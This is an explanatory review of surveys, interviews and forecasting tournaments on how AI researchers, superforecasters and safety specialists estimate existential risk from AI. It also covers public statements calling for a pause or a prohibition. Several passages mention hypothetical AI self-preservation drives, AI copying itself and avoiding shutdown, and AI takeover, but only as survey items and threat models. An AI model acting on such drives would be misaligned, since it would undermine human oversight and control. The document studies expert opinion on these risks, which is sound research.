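The team started from 165,226 people who had posted papers since 2020 in four AI-related categories of an online preprint repository. It emailed a random sample of 99,516, sent two reminders and offered no payment. This group is broader than the conference authors in the AI Impacts surveys, because it includes social scientists who study AI and people who apply it in other sciences. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 71% had a PhD.

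The paper's response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but only 5,318 people, or 5.3% of those invited, finished it. The team analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3%, which is presumably the source of the 4% that Katja Grace compared with the 15% for her own survey. Because so few of those invited replied, non-response bias could be large in either direction.

Of the 4,260, 3,718 filled in the blank box. The team sorted their answers by hand into 51 categories and allowed up to three categories per answer. Some of the results were:

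| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Loss of human agency or meaning | 1.0% |

About 126 people named existential risk, and fifteen categories were larger.

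The apparent size of the worry depends partly on how the team categorized answers. It counted existential risk separately from alignment (getting AI systems to act on human values and interests), superintelligent AI, unspecified safety fears and loss of human agency. One answer in the last category mentioned the "eventual disempowerment of humans", which closely resembles half of the usual definition of existential risk. The five categories add up to 12%, but a single answer could fall into several of them, so the share of people with at least one such worry is between 4% and 12%.

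Some of those people had more ordinary problems in mind, such as relying on AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it serves people's interests. But some answers about malicious use may have been about catastrophes. Karanam, who coded most of the answers, noted in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents gave details of the misuse they feared, so we can't tell how many were thinking of an engineered pandemic and how many of email scams.

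### Why a worry not volunteered is not a worry denied

The UCL question asked for only one answer, so a researcher who thinks AI will certainly spread misinformation and has a 5% chance of causing extinction could reasonably write "misinformation". A researcher who thinks extinction is impossible could give the same answer.

In the same survey, 77% of respondents picked misinformation from a list of possible harms, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), but only 8.8% named it in the blank box. Leaving a harm out of the blank box therefore doesn't show that a researcher dismisses it, and this applies equally to the 96.6% who didn't name existential risk. Respondents picked misinformation from the list about nine times as often as they named it in the box, but the ratio could be quite different for extinction, so multiplying the 3.4% who named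 existential risk by nine wouldn't reliably estimate how many would have picked extinction from a list.

An open question measures what people think of first, while a prompted question measures what they will accept when someone else raises it, which can mislead in the opposite direction. Thomas Dietterich objected to the AI Impacts survey on these grounds. The same objection applies to a study that had 272 experts rate a set of AI risks using the Delphi method, in which experts usually answer in several rounds. MIT Sloan summarised one result as showing that catastrophic risks were "far above standard tolerability thresholds". Experts who start from a list of risks may mean every rating they give, but their ratings can't show whether they would have thought of catastrophe unprompted.

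The UCL result is evidence against the common impression that AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction. It also fits the AI Impacts results, in which false information was the most common worry and the median for extinction was still 5%. Karanam went further and answered the question in the article's title with "our survey suggests not", but the article also cautions that the 3% figure "doesn’t tell the full story", partly because a larger group worried about alignment and control.

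O'Donovan and colleagues also concluded that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence, but their own data make that doubtful. When they asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most tasks, is inevitable, 51% agreed and 24% disagreed. They left the term undefined, so respondents may have agreed to different things, but it's hard to reconcile a majority calling AGI inevitable with a view of AI as an ordinary technology. Those who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to worry most about existential risk or alignment (5%, compared with 1% of those who didn't) and less likely to worry most about hype (2%, compared with 10%).

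General questions about risks and benefits are an even weaker guide to views on extinction, because someone can expect large benefits and also a small chance of disaster. In the UCL survey, 54% said AI has more benefits than risks, 33% said the two were about equal, and 9% said the risks were greater. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey by Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. Only 21% of the public took that view.

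### Whether sceptics know the arguments

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tried to explain the disagreement by asking 111 people with experience in machine learning how well they knew some technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. The survey went to 1,090 people, mostly people who had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% replied. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that paid for the study. In the survey, AGI meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

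| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
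| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The last three columns give average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of 1/7, so probably only seven of them answered.

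At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both the first and third statements, because 77% and 43% add up to 120%. The two statements are compatible, though they sound like opposites, because a researcher can think that colleagues should attend to a danger and also that its publicists exaggerate it.

One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. This idea is a step in the argument for AI risk.

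Only 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The paper's abstract describes the 21% as those who "had heard of" the term, which understates how many had. 47% had a good knowledge of the AI alignment problem in general, and 23% knew "scalable oversight", methods of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

People who knew these terms were less likely to dismiss the danger. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, which means it can account for about 5% (the square of the correlation) of the variation in that view in this sample.

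Field suggested that some scepticism may come more from not knowing safety research than from disagreeing with it. If so, explaining the arguments should change minds. But the causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read the literature, and safety researchers learn the vocabulary as part of their job. Respondents may also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. Half of them expected advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation, which is much of what instrumental convergence claims, although most of them barely knew the term.

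As an experiment, the study had respondents read one of four passages, assigned at random, and rate the statements again. Three were Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article on AI misuse that left out AGI and existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the alarming passages had much the same effect as the magazine article. This is some evidence, though not strong, against the idea that sceptics simply haven't heard the case. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, and a few minutes' reading doesn't make someone familiar with the literature.

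Sceptics could also argue the reverse, that worry comes from not knowing how the systems work, since the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar than others with ordinary machine learning. The sample included too few safety researchers to give either argument much support.

The answers formed two clusters. People who expected AIs to remain tools also tended to think that operators could switch them off, that others overstated the risks and that AGI should come soon. People who expected AIs to act as agents tended to hold the opposite views. Oren Etzioni's 2015 objection that the dystopian picture confuses intelligence with autonomy belongs to the first cluster. If researchers disagree about what kind of thing advanced AI will be, asking them for a probability will show that they disagree but not why.

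### Interviews about automated AI research

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviews were about AI that does AI research, the starting point for recursive self-improvement. Twenty of the 25 researchers identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

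The team had invited 182 people. Of the 25 who agreed, seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The team found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, including one on self-improving models, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Most of them had already thought about the subject, so their 80% is weak evidence of what AI researchers as a whole think. One PhD student told the interviewers that most researchers don't even think about the problem.

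In these interviews, a "severe risk" could be something short of extinction. In 18 of the interviews, researchers said automated AI research would make other AI dangers worse. In 17, they feared that progress would outrun people's ability to understand or regulate it. Six researchers worried that whoever automated research first would gain lasting power over everybody else, and six worried that people like themselves would lose their jobs or their relevance.

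Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt that the process would be explosive, such as limited computing power or the difficulty of telling a good research idea from a bad one. At least 11 of those 16 must also have been among the 20 who ranked the risk among the worst. They evidently thought a development could be dangerous without being as fast as an intelligence explosion.

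Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers pointed to progress they had seen inside their companies and said that their leaders encouraged discussion of the risks. One academic described scepticism as part of university culture, and another participant said that people who raised such scenarios there could be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Each side also had an explanation for the other's view. People who already believe in rapid progress tend to join the companies, and sceptics noted that companies have investors to impress. Researchers at frontier companies have both better information and stronger incentives, so the gap between the groups can't show which is right.

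The people interviewed agreed about the danger but not about how to address it. They were split on "red lines", limits that would trigger a large response from developers or governments if an AI system crossed them. Some thought a precise limit would miss the real danger and a vague one would be impossible to enforce. Others feared that governments would set the limits too early and block useful work, or too late to matter. Almost all favoured some form of transparency, such as requiring companies to report how far they had automated their research.

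The counts are approximate. The team used an AI model, Claude, to help sort participants' positions into categories, and the paper's counts are not always consistent. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 researchers expected companies to keep their most capable research systems for internal use or for governments, but according to the results section, half of the 20 who gave a clear view expected internal use. The main message of *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), an August 2026 essay on the interviews, was that researchers at top AI companies worry more about automating their own job than any other.

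### People who work on existential risk

The highest estimates come from people who work on AI existential risk. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, surveyed the people due to attend, asking for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%.

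People often use these figures as P(doom) estimates, but the question didn't mention AI. One respondent's probability came mostly from events such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Others disagreed about what counts as disempowerment, and some would not count a future in which AIs are in charge but human values still shape what happens. The figures therefore can't be compared directly with the 5% median for AI-caused extinction or disempowerment in the AI Impacts survey.

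Even with identical wording, safety leaders could not stand for the field, because their opinion about the risk is part of the reason they are in the sample. Suppose there are 10,000 AI researchers. Of these, 9,800 put the risk at 5%, 200 put it at 30%, and the 200 all go to work on safety. The average for the whole field is

(9,800 × 5% + 200 × 30%) ÷ 10,000 = 5.5%.

A survey of only the safety researchers would give 30%, even if the rest of the field were ten times larger or thought the risk was zero.

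It is still reasonable to listen to specialists, because they have spent more time on the question than the average conference author, much as epidemiologists know more about pandemics than most doctors do. But people who study the arguments for AI risk and find them weak have little reason to stay in AI safety, whereas someone can become an epidemiologist without believing that a terrible pandemic is likely. A meeting of the field's leaders will therefore include few people who studied the arguments and were unconvinced. The survey is good evidence of what committed specialists believe, but the organisers warned that the group probably leans towards people who already thought the risks deserved dedicated work.

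The specialists also disagreed with one another. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%, and nine people said 70% or more. When the organisers asked where the community should put its resources, 73% wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, they slightly favoured putting fewer resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, the scenario most closely associated with the field. Before answering, some had read memos arguing for more work on preventing people from seizing power, so the organisers may have influenced that result.

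### Whether development should slow

The UCL team also asked researchers whether "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". It published its first results in March 2025 as *Visions, values, voices* (2025). Tech Brew reported that four in ten respondents disagreed and 29% agreed; the rest took neither side.

Someone who disagrees with "as quickly as possible" may be content with the present pace, or may want faster progress within sensible limits. The 40% is therefore an upper limit on support for slowing down among those who took a side, and it's in line with the 35% who preferred slower progress in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to want the fastest possible development and to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry. Believing that AGI is coming seems to raise both hopes and fears, though not necessarily in the same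 people.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), whose 2009 panel had been sceptical of an intelligence explosion, set up a new panel in 2024. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), 24 experienced researchers worked on 17 topics until spring 2025, and a survey of 475 AI researchers added other views. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported that 67% of the survey's respondents were in academia and 53% were in North America. The panel's report, AAAI (2025), has a separate chapter on AGI.

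O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% of those respondents put giving AI systems "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of pursuing AGI directly, while the other 23% put AGI first. This large majority favored caution about the goal of research, but they didn't necessarily want to stop or slow it. Few people would choose an unacceptable balance of risks and benefits, and a researcher who chose the cautious option could still want AGI research to continue at full speed alongside other work. In the same survey, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. People who believe this have less reason to want a slowdown on account of AGI, however dangerous they think it would be.

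*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That would be a striking change from the 35% in 2023, and a shift is plausible in a year when staff at AI companies were petitioning for a slower pace. But comparing the two figures requires the new survey's questionnaire and a description of its sample. "Slowing or stopping" combines two different policies, and a researcher might support either one only if every country took part. A survey that drew mainly on people worried about AI could also find a majority without anyone having changed their mind. Until those details are available, the figure can't establish that researchers have changed their views, though it is a reason to ask the 2023 question again.

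AI Impacts' newer survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, has a subtitle that calls advanced AI "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". This wording suggests that researchers expect advanced AI sooner than before and are still concerned about it, but it doesn't show how many people favour a slower pace.

### Agreement by proposition

Researchers agree most on supporting safety work and much less on slowing development. The table leaves out the autumn 2026 survey because its sample and wording are unconfirmed. The other surveys used different questions, so averaging their results would be misleading.

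| Proposition | Survey | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is possible | Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI |
| | Field, 111 experts | 77% say technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks; 43% say others overstate them |
| | Summit attendees, 2026 | Everyone gave at least 5%, with a median of 25%, for all causes before 2100 |
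| Safety research deserves more priority | Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 70% agree |
| | Field, 111 experts | Related question: 17% say safety work often slows important progress and wastes time |
| | AAAI panel's survey, 475 researchers | Related question: 77% put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit before the direct pursuit of AGI |
| | Summit attendees, 2026 | 73% want more work on AI-enabled seizures of power; a slight lean towards less on misaligned AI |
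| Extinction is a leading concern | O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 3.4% name existential risk as their main worry |
| | Field and colleagues, 2025 | Related question: 20 of 25 rank automated AI research among the most severe risks |
| Development should slow | Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 35% prefer slower progress, 38% faster |
| | O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | About 40% oppose development "as quickly as possible"; 29% support it |
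| | Field, 111 experts | Little agreement on when to build AGI, within or between professions |
| | Field and colleagues, 2025 | Split on red lines; almost all favour transparency |

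## Experts and forecasters who tried to persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better predictions, has twice had people who disagree about AI risk argue at length, which survey respondents don't have to do. Both times the two sides finished almost as far apart as they began. If they disagreed because they hadn't heard each other's reasons, arguing should have narrowed the gap more.

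### The 2022 tournament

Forecasting tournaments normally reward the people whose predictions turn out to be right, which doesn't work for questions about 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a research proposal from March 2022, described tournaments that would score short-range questions as usual and try new methods on long-range ones.

From June to October 2022, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions that were settled within two years. The other 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

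According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone. The organisers then grouped superforecasters with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Later they merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second round of debate, and then everyone submitted individual forecasts again. Each team also wrote up the main arguments its members had made on either side.

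FRI offered prizes for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy. For outcomes after 2030, it used "reciprocal scoring", in which forecasters give their own estimates and also predict what the experts and the superforecasters will say. They earn more the closer those predictions are to the actual answers. This lets FRI pay forecasters without waiting until 2100, but it rewards them for knowing what the group thinks, even if the group is wrong.

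The median forecasts for AI, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, restate from the tournament report, were:

| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |

A "catastrophe" meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and "extinction" included any fall in the population below 5,000. These figures are easy to confuse with the tournament's results for all causes combined. In those results, the median domain expert gave a 6% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of catastrophe, and the median superforecaster gave 1% and 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

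The AI experts' 3% is a little below the 5% median in the AI Impacts surveys, which also counted permanent disempowerment. The tournament didn't count it, so someone who expected AI to take control of the world but leave most people alive could have put both of the tournament's risks close to zero. This difference matters because one of the most common arguments for a low forecast was that killing everybody is extremely difficult. Several teams pointed to isolated peoples and remote islands that an AI would have little reason to attack.

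### Why so few people moved

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that neither side "materially moved" the other's views in four months of discussion. They suggested that participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, which is easier to do when nobody will check the answer for decades. In support, they noted that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

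The overestimation suggests that these people had spent a lot of time among others who agreed with them. The contrast between their short-run and long-run forecasts is weaker evidence of this, because someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it far exceeds human abilities would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, gave a more mundane explanation, that the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. He also admitted he had forgotten that some smart people considered recent AI progress mostly hype, and he was unprepared to argue with them. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the results in *The Extinction Tournament* on his blog Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had barely met the arguments about AI and extinction before. A couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other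 questions was probably too little time to absorb them.

The experts also may not have been representative of their fields. Just over half of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, versus 9% of the superforecasters. An expert willing to spend months debating existential risk may well be more open to the idea than a typical colleague, in which case the gap between the groups partly reflects how FRI recruited them.

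Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This may not support the sceptics' view, because superforecasters did better on this measure only by predicting other superforecasters more accurately. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers. Superforecasters are a small community who have often discussed forecasts together, so their advantage may come from knowing one another.

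### Eight weeks of argument about AI alone

FRI designed a second study to address these objections. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts, and all had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them.

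The sceptics did assigned reading on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from organisations including DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might resolve their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

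The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition too leaves out a prosperous world in which people have permanently lost control.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
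|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics had little to do with even the small change in the concerned group. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

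At the end, each side could summarise the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the dispute. The summaries also count against Field's suggestion that some scepticism comes from not knowing safety research, at least for these 11 sceptics, whom FRI had picked for their careful reasoning and willingness to collaborate.

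The two groups still disagreed when the question included catastrophes that left survivors. FRI asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median answer was 32% in the concerned group and 1% in the sceptical group.

### The questions that might have changed minds

Participants and staff came up with about 250 candidate "cruxes", most of them questions with an answer by 2030 that ought to change someone's estimate of the risk. FRI judged a crux by how much the answer would change the estimate and how likely that answer was. One of the study's examples is Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate rises to 28%, and if it doesn't, her estimate falls to 15.7%. The two possibilities have to average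 out to what she believes now:

0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%.

By the study's standards this is a good crux, even though neither answer would move Alice very far.

The table gives each group's median answers for some of the real questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row won't average out exactly, as Alice's do.

| By 2030 | Chance of "yes": concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk if yes / no | Sceptics' risk if yes / no |
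|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find AI that can replicate itself and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about AI risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Progress in technologies that could cause extinction | 40% / 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
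| A six-month pause | 5% / 3% | 9% / 21.8% | 0.09% / 0.10% |

Learning the answer to the question about self-replication would bring the two sides closest. A "yes" would have multiplied the median sceptic's estimate by ten, but the sceptics gave it only a 1% chance. FRI calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, a reduction of about 5%.

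Part of the reason is mathematical. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because a 10% chance of believing 1% already averages out to 0.1%. Anyone with a very low estimate has to expect most future evidence to barely change it.

The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants cared most about alignment research, while the sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of AI systems actually seeking power. Several popular topics, such as faster economic growth by 2030 or a legal requirement to test models before release, would not have changed the median estimate in either group. Both groups cared whether people like themselves changed their minds. They may defer to their peers, but Rosenberg and colleagues thought it more likely that they would take such a change as a sign of surprising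 new information.

When asked about a pause, participants mostly said what they would believe in a world where the pause had happened, including whatever had led people to agree to it. The concerned group's fall to 9% is therefore not an estimate of how much a pause would reduce the risk.

### A disagreement about speed

Both groups thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The sceptics gave a median chance of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by then. But when FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

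The two groups' forecasts were close when they considered the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very bad in that time. These outcomes include much more than existential catastrophe, so the longer period explains only part of the agreement.

Rosenberg and colleagues traced the remaining difference to beliefs that have little to do with AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. It's hard to see what could happen by 2030 that would show which starting point is better for a forecast about 2100.

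### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts against those answers and reported that superforecasters and experts had performed about equally well overall. The questions covered climate technology, weapons and disease as well as AI.

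Both groups tended to underestimate AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts predicted 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Scott Alexander noticed another miss soon after the tournament. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $65 million, but outside estimates for GPT-4 alone were already around $60 million.

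The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* says one aim of the scoring was to learn whether people with particular views about long-term risk make more accurate short-term forecasts. The tournament was poorly suited to showing this because the people most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. Their scores on those questions could differ little, whoever is right about 2100.

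Timing is also a reason to give the misses on AI somewhat less weight. A forecast of slow progress can be proven wrong as soon as something happens ahead of schedule, while a forecast that AI will transform the world by 2040 can't be proven wrong until then.

### The standing panel

In June 2025, FRI started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves over three years. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part in the second wave. The experts were computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people working in industry. One question was how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert spent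 44 minutes on each survey in the first three waves.

The panel's first results caused a dispute. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …*, a critic complained that respondents had to choose one of the three, even if they expected less progress than the slow scenario described.

A second problem was that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) misreported what the percentages meant. The question asked panellists to predict how the panel itself would eventually judge the matter, but FRI reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. A panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of colleagues to call it rapid, should answer 20% for the rapid scenario despite thinking it has no chance of happening. After criticism in the comments on its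 post *Introducing LEAP*, FRI corrected both the report and the post, and a blogger writing as titotal published a full explanation of the error. The correction affects the interpretation of that question only, not the panel's other forecasts.

In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported results from the eighth wave. Panellists forecast when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. In 2022 the superforecasters had expected slower AI progress than the experts did. They now gave a slightly earlier date, though three years is a small difference in a forecast that far ahead. Panellists also forecast near-term progress on a benchmark of how long a task AI can complete, so it should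 be possible to check their accuracy on AI long before 2050. For the first time, the institute repeated an earlier question, on AI's effect on society by 2040.

The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, covered harm from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reported that both experts and superforecasters thought a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050. Such an event could fall far short of extinction, so this doesn't mean that superforecasters have adopted the experts' view of existential risk.

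### Whose forecasts deserve weight

Superforecasters have a track record that others have checked, which most AI experts lack. Research on earlier tournaments found that the best forecasters stayed accurate over several years, so luck can't explain their results. They ask how often similar things have happened before and are wary of predictions that need many steps to go a certain way, and these habits might also help with questions about the more distant future. Whether AI could wipe out humanity also depends on wars, weapons and how governments respond, and knowing how to build a language model does little to help someone predict those.

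However, almost all of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from questions that were soon settled. In one large comparison, the average question stayed open for 214 days. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied 25-year forecasts and found that experts still beat simple extrapolation from past rates on at least some types of question, but were much less accurate than over two years. Nobody has a comparable record for events 75 years away. Past frequencies are also of little use for predicting something that has never happened. Superforecasters were also slower than the experts to see how quickly AI would improve.

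The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress give some reason to adjust their estimates of extinction risk. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. Among the superforecasters who replied, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. If the superforecasters were wrong only about timing, their estimate should be about four times higher, which is still well below the experts'. The experts' better record on AI progress doesn't justify raising it to their level, because predicting what AI can do is different from predicting whether people will keep it under control.

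Even waiting until 2100 would tell us little about which group was right. The sceptics gave a 0.12% chance of catastrophe and the concerned participants gave 20%, so they assigned 99.88% and 80% to humanity surviving. Survival would therefore favour the sceptics by only about 1.25 to 1. A catastrophe might leave nobody to compare the forecasts, though it would favour the concerned group by more than 160 to 1.

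Some decisions may not depend much on who is right. In the tournament, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks. One sceptic in the follow-up study wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% chance of losing most of humanity and a 25% chance. That view is easy to accept when the policy is more safety research, but a decision on a long pause in AI development could depend on whether the risk is 0.12% or 20%.

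## Scientists' public statements from 2023 to 2025

Unlike anonymous survey respondents, people who sign a public statement let colleagues and employers see their views. Between March 2023 and October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed at least one of three statements about advanced AI. One called for a six-month pause, one warned of the risk of extinction without calling for a halt, and one called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

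### What each text asked for

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 letter and the Asilomar principles, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key developers. If developers couldn't arrange it quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outsiders would check compliance. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the request did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market.

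The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm, none of which requires a pause. It listed loss of control of civilisation as a danger alongside propaganda and lost jobs, but its main text didn't mention extinction. It gave no way to measure whether a system is more powerful than GPT-4, as Margaret Mitchell complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

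On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and hoped that a short text would make this easier and show how many people were worried. Signing it means agreeing that the risk is real and deserves serious effort, but not taking a position on how near it is or whether development should slow.

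The October 2025 statement, also from the Future of Life Institute, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which it defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) explains that the prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. Unlike the 2023 letter's proposal, the prohibition would let companies train somewhat better models, but it has no end date.

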